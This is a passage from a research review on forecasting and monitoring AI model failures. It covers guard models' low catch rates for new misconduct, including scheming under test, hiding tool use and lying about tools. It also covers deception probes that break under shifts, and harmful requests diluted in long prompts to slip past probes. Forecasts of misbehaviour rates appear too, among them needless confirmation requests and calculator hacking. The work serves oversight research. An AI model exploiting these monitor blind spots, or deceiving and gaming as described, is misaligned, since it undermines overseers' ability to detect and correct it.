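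The distinction helps explain why repeated sampling can mislead. A model that commits to the same wrong approach every time may give the same wrong answer 15 times out of 15, and the agreement looks like certainty. Agreement was still the stronger signal in practice. On graduate-level science questions, it had a PR-AUC of about 0.78 for three models, compared with about 0.42 for the token measurements from a single answer. Agreement was stronger even for the model whose failures on those questions Thoria and colleagues classed as committed. Combining the two signals added between 0.03 and 0.05, which is small enough to be due to chance.

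Popular misconceptions are a likely source of confident errors. In *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*, Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026) measured how hard they had to push on a model's activations to change its answer. Wrong answers usually took a weaker push to change than right ones, with AUROCs from 0.56 to 0.75 for telling the two apart. But for one Llama model, wrong answers to questions about common misconceptions took almost three times as strong a push to change as wrong answers to trivia questions.

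### Monitors and new kinds of misconduct

A guard model is a classifier that estimates the probability that a conversation is unsafe. Commercial guards have learned from so many known failures that outsiders can't tell which failures are new to them. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues avoided this problem in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, which introduced the MOOD benchmark. They trained their own guards on about 85,000 conversations that left out seven kinds of failure, and tested the guards on those seven. The base models' earlier training data may have described such failures, but the guards' training data included no labelled examples of them.

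They also tested whether a detector of unfamiliar text could help. A guard estimates whether a conversation is unsafe, while a detector estimates how much it differs from the training data. One detector uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds the text on average, after training on safe conversations. Another uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a conversation's activations are from their usual values, relative to how much each normally varies. If one activation usually varies by about 1 and another by about 10, a deviation of 3 in the first is more unusual than a deviation of 10 in the second. (The full formula also allows for activations that tend to vary together.)

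Feng and colleagues added the detector's score to the guard's, weighting it as heavily as they could without missing more of the familiar unsafe conversations. They then set each system's alarm threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. The table shows the share of unsafe conversations each system caught, with guards built on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

| Kind of failure | Guard alone | Guard and Mahalanobis distance | Guard and both detectors |
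|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat safety training) | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Scheming while aware of a possible test | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
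| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Average of the seven new kinds | 31.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

Feng and colleagues report higher averages, 38.8% for the guard alone and 45.7% for the guard with both detectors, because they include the familiar conversations. With or without those conversations, the detectors add about 7 or 8 points, and most of the new failures still go uncaught. Perplexity helped with flattery, where many of the words are unusual, but not with lies about tools, where a few odd tokens in a long, ordinary conversation barely change the average perplexity. An ensemble of five guards did slightly worse than one because the five gave very similar scores.

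On the seven new kinds, a 1.5-billion-parameter guard with both detectors caught an average of 29.9%, slightly more than the 28.5% caught by a 32-billion-parameter guard from the same family without detectors.

More varied training data helped guards catch only some kinds of failure. For each of seven kinds, Feng and colleagues compared one guard trained on all six others with six separate guards, each trained on one of those six. They counted a conversation as caught by the separate guards if any of them flagged it. With the smallest Gemma model, the guard trained on six kinds caught 70% of the scheming conversations, compared with 36% for the separate guards together. For jailbreaks, the figures were 44% and 46%. Developers therefore can't assume that training a guard on more kinds of known failure will help it catch a new kind.

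Detectors of unfamiliar text also raise false alarms. When Feng and colleagues translated harmless conversations into Swahili, the system with the Mahalanobis detector flagged 98.4% of them. This problem is easy to fix once someone has noticed it. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data lowered the rate to 7.6% without reducing the share of failures caught. The guard alone flagged no Swahili conversations, but the benchmark has no unsafe ones in Swahili, so the guard might have missed those too.

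Even the 1% false alarm rate is hard to manage in a large service. With a million safe conversations a day, the system would flag 10,000, and more if users' habits drifted from the reference data.

### Probes for truth and deception

Probes need much less compute than guard models because they use activations the language model has already computed. Many are linear, which means they multiply each activation by a fixed weight and add up the results. Researchers have trained probes to detect false statements, lies and harmful requests, often with nearly perfect scores on data similar to the training data.

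These scores can drop sharply when the kind of falsehood changes. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested probes on Llama-3.3-70B. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of data it was trained on, and probes for five basic types of truth worked well on one another's data. But a probe trained on "expectation-inverted" lies scored about 0.28 on the five basic types, far worse than guessing. Reversing its output would have given about 0.72, but knowing to reverse it would require labels from the new data.

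A probe trained on all the types together did well on all of them, so the activations contained a more general signal. The narrow probe had learned something like a shortcut, so the choice of training examples matters. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters who assert falsehoods. The probes differed mainly in their training data, and a probe trained on bare factual statements could struggle when similar content appeared in a chat.

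Changes that have nothing to do with truth can also make a probe fail. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reviews several examples, including work by Kumar in which a change of writing style alone reduced the accuracy of probes on 27-billion-parameter models to chance. In another study it describes, further training a model with rewards weakened deception probes trained on other subject areas but not those trained on the area in question. Developers therefore need to retest a model's probes after updating it.

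One response is to collect much broader training data. *Telling FIBS* (2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of tasks and reports that probes trained on them detect sabotage, as well as deception that the model does not put into words. Nineteen of the families consist of an existing dataset with an added follow-up question, such as whether the model had answered accurately. This shared format may make the collection less varied than its size suggests.

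### Attacks hidden in long prompts

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on very long ones in which a harmful request came before, after or between large amounts of ordinary computer code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

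The simplest probe failed because it averages its scores across all the tokens in a prompt. Suppose it gives each token of a 50-token attack a score of 4 and each ordinary token a score of −1, and raises an alarm if the average is above zero. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is (50 × 4 − 50) / 100 = 1.5, so the probe catches the attack. In a prompt of 100,000 tokens, the average is about −1, so the probe misses the same attack. An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, had almost the same difficulty.

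| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of a linear probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest average in any ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Sum of 20 separate maximum scores | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
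| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to judge the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Using the highest score in a small window prevents dilution, since the attack in the example would still score 4. But a long prompt has more harmless passages that might score highly by chance, which is probably why one design flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. Training on long prompts also worked, but it made training 22 times as expensive.

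Kramár and colleagues selected the window probe for further study, although it missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation, compared with 14% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Passing the uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to the language model produced fewer errors than the probe alone and cost far less than having the language model read everything. The probe did better on long prompts because Kramár and colleagues knew in advance to prepare for longer inputs. The work informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini.

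### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

Some researchers hoped that probes would transfer better if they relied on a few meaningful features. Such features can come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of features, with only a few of the thousands available active at a time. Some of these features seem to have clear meanings, such as a mention of a living room. A probe that uses only a handful of them should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns than one that uses every activation.

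Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested probes on 113 classification tasks, eight of which had a version with shifted inputs. To shift the inputs, they translated prompts, altered names, replaced historical figures with cartoon characters or used existing collections of harder examples. Logistic regression on the model's activations generally transferred better to these inputs than probes built on sparse autoencoder features.

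A single feature identified English prompts containing the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the prompts into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64, and the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all. Its label was accurate for English but did not indicate this limit. They also used another AI model to identify features that looked irrelevant to the task, then removed those features from the probes. This raised the AUROC by 0.02 and 0.05 on two of the tasks, much less than the probes had lost under the shift. Irrelevant features therefore accounted for only a small part of the loss, and relevant features often failed to transfer too.

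Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result in 2025 for detecting harmful requests. They trained probes on one pair of datasets and tested them on others, which included new jailbreaks and harmless tasks built around harmful text, such as listing synonyms for its key words. A plain linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on the new data. Probes that used a single feature could not fit the training data. Probes that used about 20 features fitted it well but did distinctly worse than the plain probe on the new data.

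Part of the explanation is that the autoencoder loses information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on activations reconstructed by the autoencoder, the AUROC was only 0.002 lower on familiar test data but 0.048 lower on the new data, so a test on familiar data alone would hardly have revealed the loss. They also suggest that harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts. If so, even a perfect autoencoder would not help. After these and other disappointing results, the team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

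The plain probe's near-perfect score is consistent with the failures of other probes, because it was tested on a narrower shift. The new data included only two unfamiliar jailbreaks and two unfamiliar kinds of harmless task, and the researchers avoided very long additions to keep the experiments fast. The test therefore could not expose the weakness that Kramár and colleagues found.

The autoencoder had also helped the plain probe indirectly, by exposing a flaw in an early version of the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. Smith and colleagues removed this and other formatting differences before training the final probes. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a collection of human and AI-written texts, where the AI texts more often ended with a full stop and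 the human ones with a space. They could also find this flaw without an autoencoder, by running a plain probe over millions of tokens of other text and checking where it responded most strongly.

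## Whether explanations of a model's internals predict its behaviour on unseen inputs

A probe can flag likely errors even if nobody knows why it works. An internal explanation goes further by describing how the model produces its answers. If the description is right, people should be able to use it to predict what the model will do on inputs nobody has tried. Most researchers instead test explanations by changing something inside the model, for instance by ablating a component, and checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies. An explanation can pass that test on familiar inputs and still be useless for predicting behaviour on new ones, so some researchers have begun to test such predictions directly.

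### Counting or nesting

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of parentheses. Two rules fitted the training data equally well. The counting rule accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires that closing parentheses never outnumber opening ones as the string is read from left to right.

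| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Where such strings appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | accept | accept | Training and standard test |
| `()))` | reject | reject | Training and standard test |
| `)(` | accept | reject | New strings only |

All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on the standard test. Li and colleagues then gave them 1,000 strings of the third kind, on which the rules disagree. Sixty-six models accepted every string, as the counting rule requires, and 28 rejected at least 90% of them. Most of the others fell in between. Eighteen models followed an unplanned third rule, accepting a new string if it began with an opening parenthesis. They can't have relied on this rule for familiar strings, because it accepts half of the ones they should reject. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early training and that the models had learned to override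 it only on familiar data.

Li and colleagues examined a model's attention heads to predict which rule it would follow. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that control how much each earlier token contributes to the processing of the current one. Each head assigns the tokens weights that sum to 1. In `()))`, the number of opening parentheses minus closing ones is 1, 0, −1 and −2 after the four symbols, so the third and fourth symbols break the nesting rule. Some heads gave every rule-breaking symbol more weight than all the other symbols, or less weight than all the others. Li and colleagues looked for heads that separated rule-breaking symbols from the rest in this way on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both.

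Among models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the new strings. The absence of the head was a less reliable sign, since about a third of the models that rejected most of the new strings didn't have one.

Li and colleagues also tested predictions on models they had not used to develop the predictor. They compared predictions from the heads with those from general attention statistics and from the training settings alone. The settings were the number of layers, the number of heads per layer and the weight decay, which is how strongly training pushes a network's weights toward zero.

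| Predictor | AUROC, models held out at random | AUROC, unseen combination of layers and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that track nesting | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the held-out models shared their settings with other models, the settings were the best predictor. The heads helped only with combinations of settings that the predictor had not encountered. The figures for randomly chosen models are also inflated, because a third of the 270 models had a single layer. None of those learned the nesting rule or had a head that tracked nesting, so they were easy to classify. The second column is therefore the fairer measure of what the heads add, though each of its averages covers only six combinations of settings, with 30 models per combination.

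### Turning statements into questions

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues removed the influence of training settings by studying 79 similar transformers that turn English statements into questions. The models had the same design and about 19 million parameters each, and differed mainly in their random starting weights and the order of their training examples.

The training examples turned statements into questions, so "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" became "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model could learn to front either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary, because they are the same word in these sentences. The two rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move." Moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?", and moving the main clause's auxiliary gives the correct question, "Does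 my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that, just before the model began its question, gave the main auxiliary more than a fifth of their attention on most familiar sentences. The presence of such a head predicted whether a model would follow the correct rule on new sentences with an AUROC of 0.76. Fifty-nine of the 79 models had one. The reported precision and recall imply that about 76% of those 59 followed the correct rule, compared with about 40% of the other 20. About 67% of all the models followed it, so the absence of such a head changes the estimate for a model more than its presence does.

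In both experiments, anyone who knows the two rules could more easily find out which one a model follows by writing a few inputs for which the rules give different answers and checking the model's answers. The search for the heads also relied on knowing the rules. The general attention statistics do not depend on knowing the nesting rule, but using them to predict a model's behaviour still requires many similar models whose behaviour on new strings is already known. The experiments therefore show that a model's internals can contain evidence about untested behaviour, although testing that behaviour directly would have been easier in these cases.

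### Checking whether a model still computes the same thing

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, by Huang, Tao and colleagues, predicts whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct will answer a particular input correctly. The method assumes that a model that solves familiar problems by computing certain intermediate results will probably solve an unfamiliar one if it still computes them.

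One of the five tasks is to complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben were at the shop. Ben gave the bag to", where the answer is Anna. According to earlier research, models solve this by working out whether the right name is the first or the second of the pair and then copying the name from that position. The position is the intermediate result. Huang, Tao and colleagues call their method counterfactual simulation, and for this task it works as follows:

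1. Find where the model represents the position. Researchers run it on pairs of familiar prompts and transplant part of the activations from one run into the other. They look for the part whose transfer changes the answer as the account implies.
2. Give the model a new prompt, such as "Léa and Hugo were at the shop. Léa gave the bag to", and record the same part of its activations. If the model is working as usual, this part should represent "second".
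3. Run the model on a familiar prompt that it answers correctly, such as the one about Anna and Ben, but insert the recorded activations.
4. Check the answer. If the inserted activations do represent "second", the model should now say Ben instead of Anna.
5. Repeat this with other familiar prompts. The share of runs that give the expected answer is the score, and a low score is a warning that the model may have got the new prompt wrong.

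If 18 of 20 runs give the expected answer, the score is 0.9. The method needs no examples of the model's mistakes, which helps when mistakes are rare. But running 20 tests per prompt takes much more compute than reading off the model's confidence.

The other tasks were to judge whether a price lies within a range, recall facts, answer MMLU's multiple-choice exam questions and follow an instruction in a task called UnlearnHP. Researchers knew how the model solved the name and price tasks, but had only partial accounts of the other three. For each task, Huang, Tao and colleagues chose two changes that should not affect the right answer but noticeably lowered the model's accuracy. The table gives AUROCs for six of these ten shifts, using the best version where a method had several.

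| Task and change | Model's accuracy before and after | Confidence | Probe on the prompt's last token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names from another language | 98%, 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Another currency format | 96%, 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Facts, with other examples in the prompt | 90%, 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Facts, in another language | 90%, 86% | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
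| MMLU with distracting text | 65%, 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| UnlearnHP, reworded | 97%, 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten shifts, and its advantage was largest on the tasks researchers understood best. On ordinary MMLU questions it had no advantage, with an AUROC of 0.785 against 0.810 for confidence. Those questions range from international law to abstract algebra and share little beyond their multiple-choice format, so the account of how the model solves them leaves out most of what determines its answers.

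This pattern limits the method's practical value. Someone who can state the complete procedure for the price task can write a one-line program that gives the right answer, so they don't need to predict whether the model is right. Predictions would be more valuable for legal or medical questions, but nobody has a comparable account of how a model answers them. Like other methods that use no new labels, this one wouldn't detect a change in the right answers, such as the change caused by the shop's shorter refund period.

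Huang, Tao and colleagues also tested whether the intermediate results matter, or only the elaborate procedure, by training the same simple kind of probe on different parts of the activations. On the tasks with names, prices and facts, a probe on the intermediate results beat one on the prompt's last token under all six shifts. It also beat a probe on the remaining activations under every shift except reworded name prompts, where its AUROC was 0.665 against 0.749. On MMLU and UnlearnHP, the probes on the intermediate results and the last token had nearly identical scores, probably because the intermediate results were located at the last token.

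### Combinations of concepts that interfere

Both methods so far run the model on something close to the case of interest. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a model's separate representations of individual concepts to try to predict which combinations of those concepts it would fail on.

Lu and colleagues base their explanation on the observation that language models represent more concepts than they have dimensions. Each concept corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of activations, and many of these directions overlap. In theory, a network can still recover the active concepts exactly if only a few are active at once. Lu and colleagues propose that real models recover them imperfectly and make more mistakes when an input combines concepts whose directions are close together.

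For a combination with n relevant directions a_1, …, a_n, they define compositional interference as

CI = max over i of (1/n) · Σ_{j ≠ i} |cos(a_i, a_j)|

The cosine is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for identical ones. For each direction, the formula adds its overlaps with all the others and divides the sum by n. The interference is the largest result. Suppose three directions A, B and C have overlaps of 0.6 for A and B, 0.3 for A and C, and 0.1 for B and C. The results are (0.6 + 0.3)/3 = 0.30 for A, about 0.23 for B and about 0.13 for C, so the interference is 0.30.

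One test used two-step questions, such as "What year was the author of *1984* born?" Lu and colleagues measured the model's activations for "author of 1984" and for "birthyear of George Orwell" and calculated the interference between them. They kept only questions for which the model answered both parts correctly, so any failure came from combining them. Another test used facts in ten languages. It compared the activations for an English prompt about a fact with a set of directions typical of texts in the target language, so the forecast did not require translating the question.

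The table shows PR-AUC, for which a random ordering scores the same as the failure rate.

| Task and model | Random ordering | Ordered by interference |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step questions, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.784 | 0.873 |
| Two-step questions, OLMo-7B | 0.786 | 0.836 |
| Two-step questions, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.603 | 0.699 |
| Facts in Dutch, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.219 | 0.419 |
| Facts in Korean, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.710 | 0.769 |
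| Facts in Japanese, Llama-2-7B | 0.398 | 0.412 |
| Facts in Chinese, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.237 | 0.226 |

Ordering by interference beat a random ordering in all ten languages for Llama-3.2-3B, and in all ten for the other two models except Chinese on Qwen. Lu and colleagues suggest that Qwen, which was trained on a lot of Chinese text, may recall some facts directly in Chinese instead of combining an English-based fact with the language.

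These gains are modest. For Llama's two-step questions, the correlation between interference and a correct answer was −0.21. When Lu and colleagues grouped the questions by interference and compared average accuracies, the correlation's magnitude was above 0.85, because averaging removes most of the differences between individual questions. The method may therefore help a developer decide which groups of questions to test first, but it poorly predicts whether the model will answer any single question correctly.

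Activations cluster by features such as prompt type, so Lu and colleagues subtract each cluster's average before measuring angles. Without this step, the method did slightly worse than random on Llama's two-step questions, and more interference was associated with more correct answers. They also chose which layer to measure by checking results on a tenth of the combined questions. The method can therefore forecast the result for a particular combination without running it, but only after some other combinations have been run.

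Lu and colleagues compared interference with a harder baseline than random ordering, using small models they trained on SCAN, an artificial language of commands such as "jump twice". They had the full training data, so they could count how often each concept appeared and how often concepts appeared together. Interference correlated more strongly with errors than either count did in 11 of 13 settings.

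To test whether the angles carry information about a specific model, researchers trained 75 more models on identical data with different random seeds. For each model, they ranked the interference scores from all 75 models, from worst to best, by how well the scores predicted that model's errors. On average, a model's own scores ranked 42nd, compared with 38th expected by chance. The difference is statistically significant but tiny, so most of the information in the angles in this case seems to be common to all models trained on the same data.

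### An illusion for a language model

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, used an explanation of a model's internals to construct inputs that make it fail. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, places line breaks in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens instead of individual letters, so it must compute how many characters the current line contains. They found that its activations represent this count as a position along a curve, and that attention heads transform the curve to estimate how much room is left. They then found character sequences, which they call visual illusions, that disrupt the count.

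Li and colleagues cite this as a case in which inspecting attention patterns led researchers to a specific way the model fails. Ordinary line-breaking tests would be unlikely to include such sequences. But a constructed illusion does not show how often the model misplaces line breaks in real use.

The explanation also seems to cover only some of the quantities that models track. Bassi and Tomar, in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for similar curves in three open models on four other tasks, such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested or where an entry stands in a table. They found such curves when the model could compute the quantity from individual tokens. The representations had more dimensions or no coherent shape when the model had to combine information from several positions or interpret meaning. The geometry also differed between model families.

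### Whether a good predictor has to be a cause

Huang, Tao and colleagues draw the general conclusion that only features the model uses to produce its answers can reliably signal its behaviour. Li and colleagues found what seems to be the opposite.

In Li and colleagues' parentheses models, the attention heads that tracked nesting came in two types. Violation-detecting heads always gave more weight to symbols that broke the nesting rule. Sign-matching heads did so only if the last symbol of the string also broke the rule, and otherwise favoured the symbols that didn't. Both types were more common in models that followed the nesting rule on new strings. Li and colleagues then made every head spread its weight evenly over all the earlier tokens, which removes any information about nesting from the attention weights. Models with violation-detecting heads became worse at rejecting badly nested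 strings, as one would expect if those heads helped to apply the rule. Models with sign-matching heads became better at it, so these heads had been suppressing the rule even though their presence predicted that a model would follow it.

In the question models, ablating the heads that had predicted the correct rule changed behaviour on new sentences by an average of less than one percentage point.

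The two sets of results are compatible because they concern different predictions. Li and colleagues predict which models have learned a rule. For that purpose, a by-product of learning the rule is as good a sign as the mechanism that applies it. They compare this with genetics, where studies can link red hair to painkiller tolerance without establishing a cause. Huang, Tao and colleagues predict which inputs a single model will get wrong. This requires a signal that varies with the input, and the presence of a head in the model does not. An intermediate result that the answer depends on is a natural candidate.

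The conflict is over the word "only". The question models are the clearest counterexample, since they contain heads that predict behaviour but have no measurable effect on it. This evidence is not conclusive, because when researchers disable a head, another component may take over and hide the head's usual role. Li and colleagues say that a feature can predict behaviour without causing it, but they don't claim that this is generally true.

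Representations that affect a model's answer do not always predict whether the answer will be right. Huang, Tao and colleagues found some in early layers that had a strong effect on the answer but barely predicted its correctness. They think the model probably computes these representations easily every time and makes its mistakes later.

Another result from Li and colleagues is a problem for causal tests more generally. Evening out the attention weights lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but often greatly changed behaviour on new strings. The correlation between the two effects was 0.24, partly because accuracy on familiar strings hardly changed. Even so, a researcher who ablated a component, saw no effect on familiar data and concluded that it was unimportant could be badly wrong about its role on new data. Li and colleagues suggest that models have backup components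 that work on familiar inputs but become unreliable on others.

Counterfactual simulation is less prone to this problem because it repeats the causal check for every new prompt. It still assumes that the model represents the intermediate result in the same part of its activations as before. If the model answered some new inputs correctly but represented the result elsewhere, the method would raise false alarms.

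### Explanations that fail on new data

A full description of a network is too complicated to follow, so explanations usually simplify it. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether these simplifications still describe the network on unfamiliar inputs. They trained transformers on nested brackets and on code completion, then simplified the networks' internal representations, for example by keeping only the directions in which the activations varied most. The simplified versions matched the originals more closely on familiar data than on new data.

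Sometimes the original model handled the new inputs correctly and the simplified model failed, so a forecast based on the simplified model would have been too pessimistic. In other cases the simplified model did better than the original, which is more dangerous because the forecast would have missed real failures.

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) shows one way a simplified version of a model can fail to predict its behaviour on unseen inputs. A small network had learned an easy feature and a hard one, and the easy one accounted for much more of the variation in its activations. With only the two main directions of variation, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but it needed at least four to identify the hard one better than chance. If the two features nearly always agree in the familiar data, nobody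 will notice that the simplified version has lost the hard one.

The data used to build an explanation can matter as much as the simplification. Arditi and colleagues had found a direction in the activations of chat models that controls whether they refuse a request. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to try to break this direction down into interpretable features in a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. An autoencoder trained on the model's activations for ordinary web text failed. Its feature most closely related to refusal was too broad and steered the model less effectively than the original direction. An autoencoder trained on conversations instead produced a much better breakdown.

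The dictionary of features failed here, not the refusal direction. It lacked an important concept because that concept rarely mattered in the text used to build it. This error is discouraging for a forecaster because a list of features doesn't show what is missing from it. Fixing it also required knowing which kind of data to add. The autoencoder feature for "living room" had a related fault, in that it existed but was too narrow and did not activate on the French phrase.

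### What a fair test requires

Lee and colleagues argue that explanations used for evaluation should meet three scientific standards. They should be falsifiable, so that some possible result would prove them wrong. They should be reproducible, so that repeated analyses find the same mechanism and it holds up when the data change. They should also be predictive, so that they state in advance what the model will do under specified conditions. Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods and find that none meets all three standards. For example, sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility, and attention patterns fail all three. The rating of attention patterns on prediction looks too harsh, because they did predict rules in Li and colleagues' models.

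They also warn that an explanation based on the geometry of representations is only as testable as the quantity it specifies. Researchers who can choose between angles, distances and numbers of dimensions after the fact can explain almost any failure. Lu and colleagues' explanation is more testable than most because they state a formula, but they still adjust the choice of layer to fit the results.

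A forecaster also needs the explanation to predict better than methods that take less work. None of these experiments shows this for a leading model. Li and colleagues used tiny networks, and the training settings often predicted behaviour better than the explanation did. Lu and colleagues used models with up to 14 billion parameters and compared their method with a random ordering. Gurnee and colleagues studied a commercial model, but they explained one skill and did not aim to outperform other predictors.

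Huang, Tao and colleagues come closest, because counterfactual simulation clearly beat confidence scores on an 8-billion-parameter model. But the confidence scores came from a single answer. Agreement between repeated answers would be a harder baseline to beat, because it was a much stronger signal than token probabilities in Thoria and colleagues' experiments. It would also be a fair baseline, since counterfactual simulation needs many runs too.

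*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) introduces a competition that allows such comparisons. Each case consists of an olympiad-level mathematics problem, a model that solves it and a type of change to the problem, such as typos, new variable names or irrelevant information. Entrants predict whether the model will fail on most of the altered versions. Every model has already solved the original problem, so scores on the originals don't help with the prediction.

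Several rules address weaknesses in earlier studies. The test uses 30 secret problems, and the organisers run all entries on their own machines, without internet access and with limited computing time. Teams may not train on labelled examples of the same types of change. They may use weights, activations, token probabilities or any other statistics of the model's behaviour, so the test compares explanations directly with signals that are easier to obtain. The task is easier than real forecasting because the organisers can leave out cases in which the effect of a change is unclear.

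Two simple methods were tested before the competition on a sample of problems, using an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. A probe on the activations at the last token of the input was right 58% of the time, and a classifier based on the model's confidence while it reasoned was right 69% of the time. The uncertainties were about 8 and 10 points, respectively, so their ranking could be due to chance. Neither method explains how the model solves the problems, but the confidence classifier's 69% is the accuracy an explanation would have to beat.

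The organisers scheduled the final leaderboard for December 1, 2026, and planned to include at least eight models, which gives about 240 test cases. For a method with 69% accuracy, sampling error on 240 independent cases would be about 6 percentage points either way. The true uncertainty is larger because the cases share the same 30 problems, and several models may fail on the same one. A test of this size could show that an explanation was far better than a confidence score, but it would probably miss a small advantage.

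## Forecasting misbehaviour rates before a model is released

Before releasing a model, a developer needs to know how often it will misbehave in ordinary use. Many safety tests cannot measure this because they use prompts written or chosen to provoke failures. A model that fails on 10% of such prompts may fail on one real message in a hundred or one in a million, depending on how common similar messages are. In June 2026, OpenAI published a method for forecasting these rates and checked its forecasts against real use.

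### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method, which has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking, and add any to the list.
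4. Have another language model grade every reply for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies it flags is the forecast. Freeze the forecasts and the grading instructions.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Suppose the shop wants to replace its model. It takes 100,000 customer messages from last month and has the new model answer each one, given the conversation so far. If the grader flags 30 replies for promising a refund that the policy forbids, the forecast is 30 per 100,000. No reweighting is necessary because the inputs are already close to real use. But the forecast depends on next month's conversations resembling last month's. Also, the old model wrote the earlier replies in each conversation, and the new model writes only one. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve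 the forecasts.

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, which covered four successive reasoning models in the GPT-5 series. Eleven were harmful content, such as harassment or help with violence, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as lying about what a tool had returned. The conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business customers, programming tools and conversations with attached files, so the results provide little evidence about those uses.

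### How accurate the forecasts were

The table shows eight of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies. The error is the forecast or the real rate, whichever is larger, divided by the other, so an error of 2 means the forecast was twice or half the real rate.

| Misbehaviour | Previous model (GPT-5.2) | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 | Error of forecast | Error of assuming no change |
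|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
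| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

The simulation's best forecast was for lying about tools, where it predicted a tripling of the rate almost exactly. Its worst was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. That forecast was 21 times too low, and assuming no change would have come much closer.

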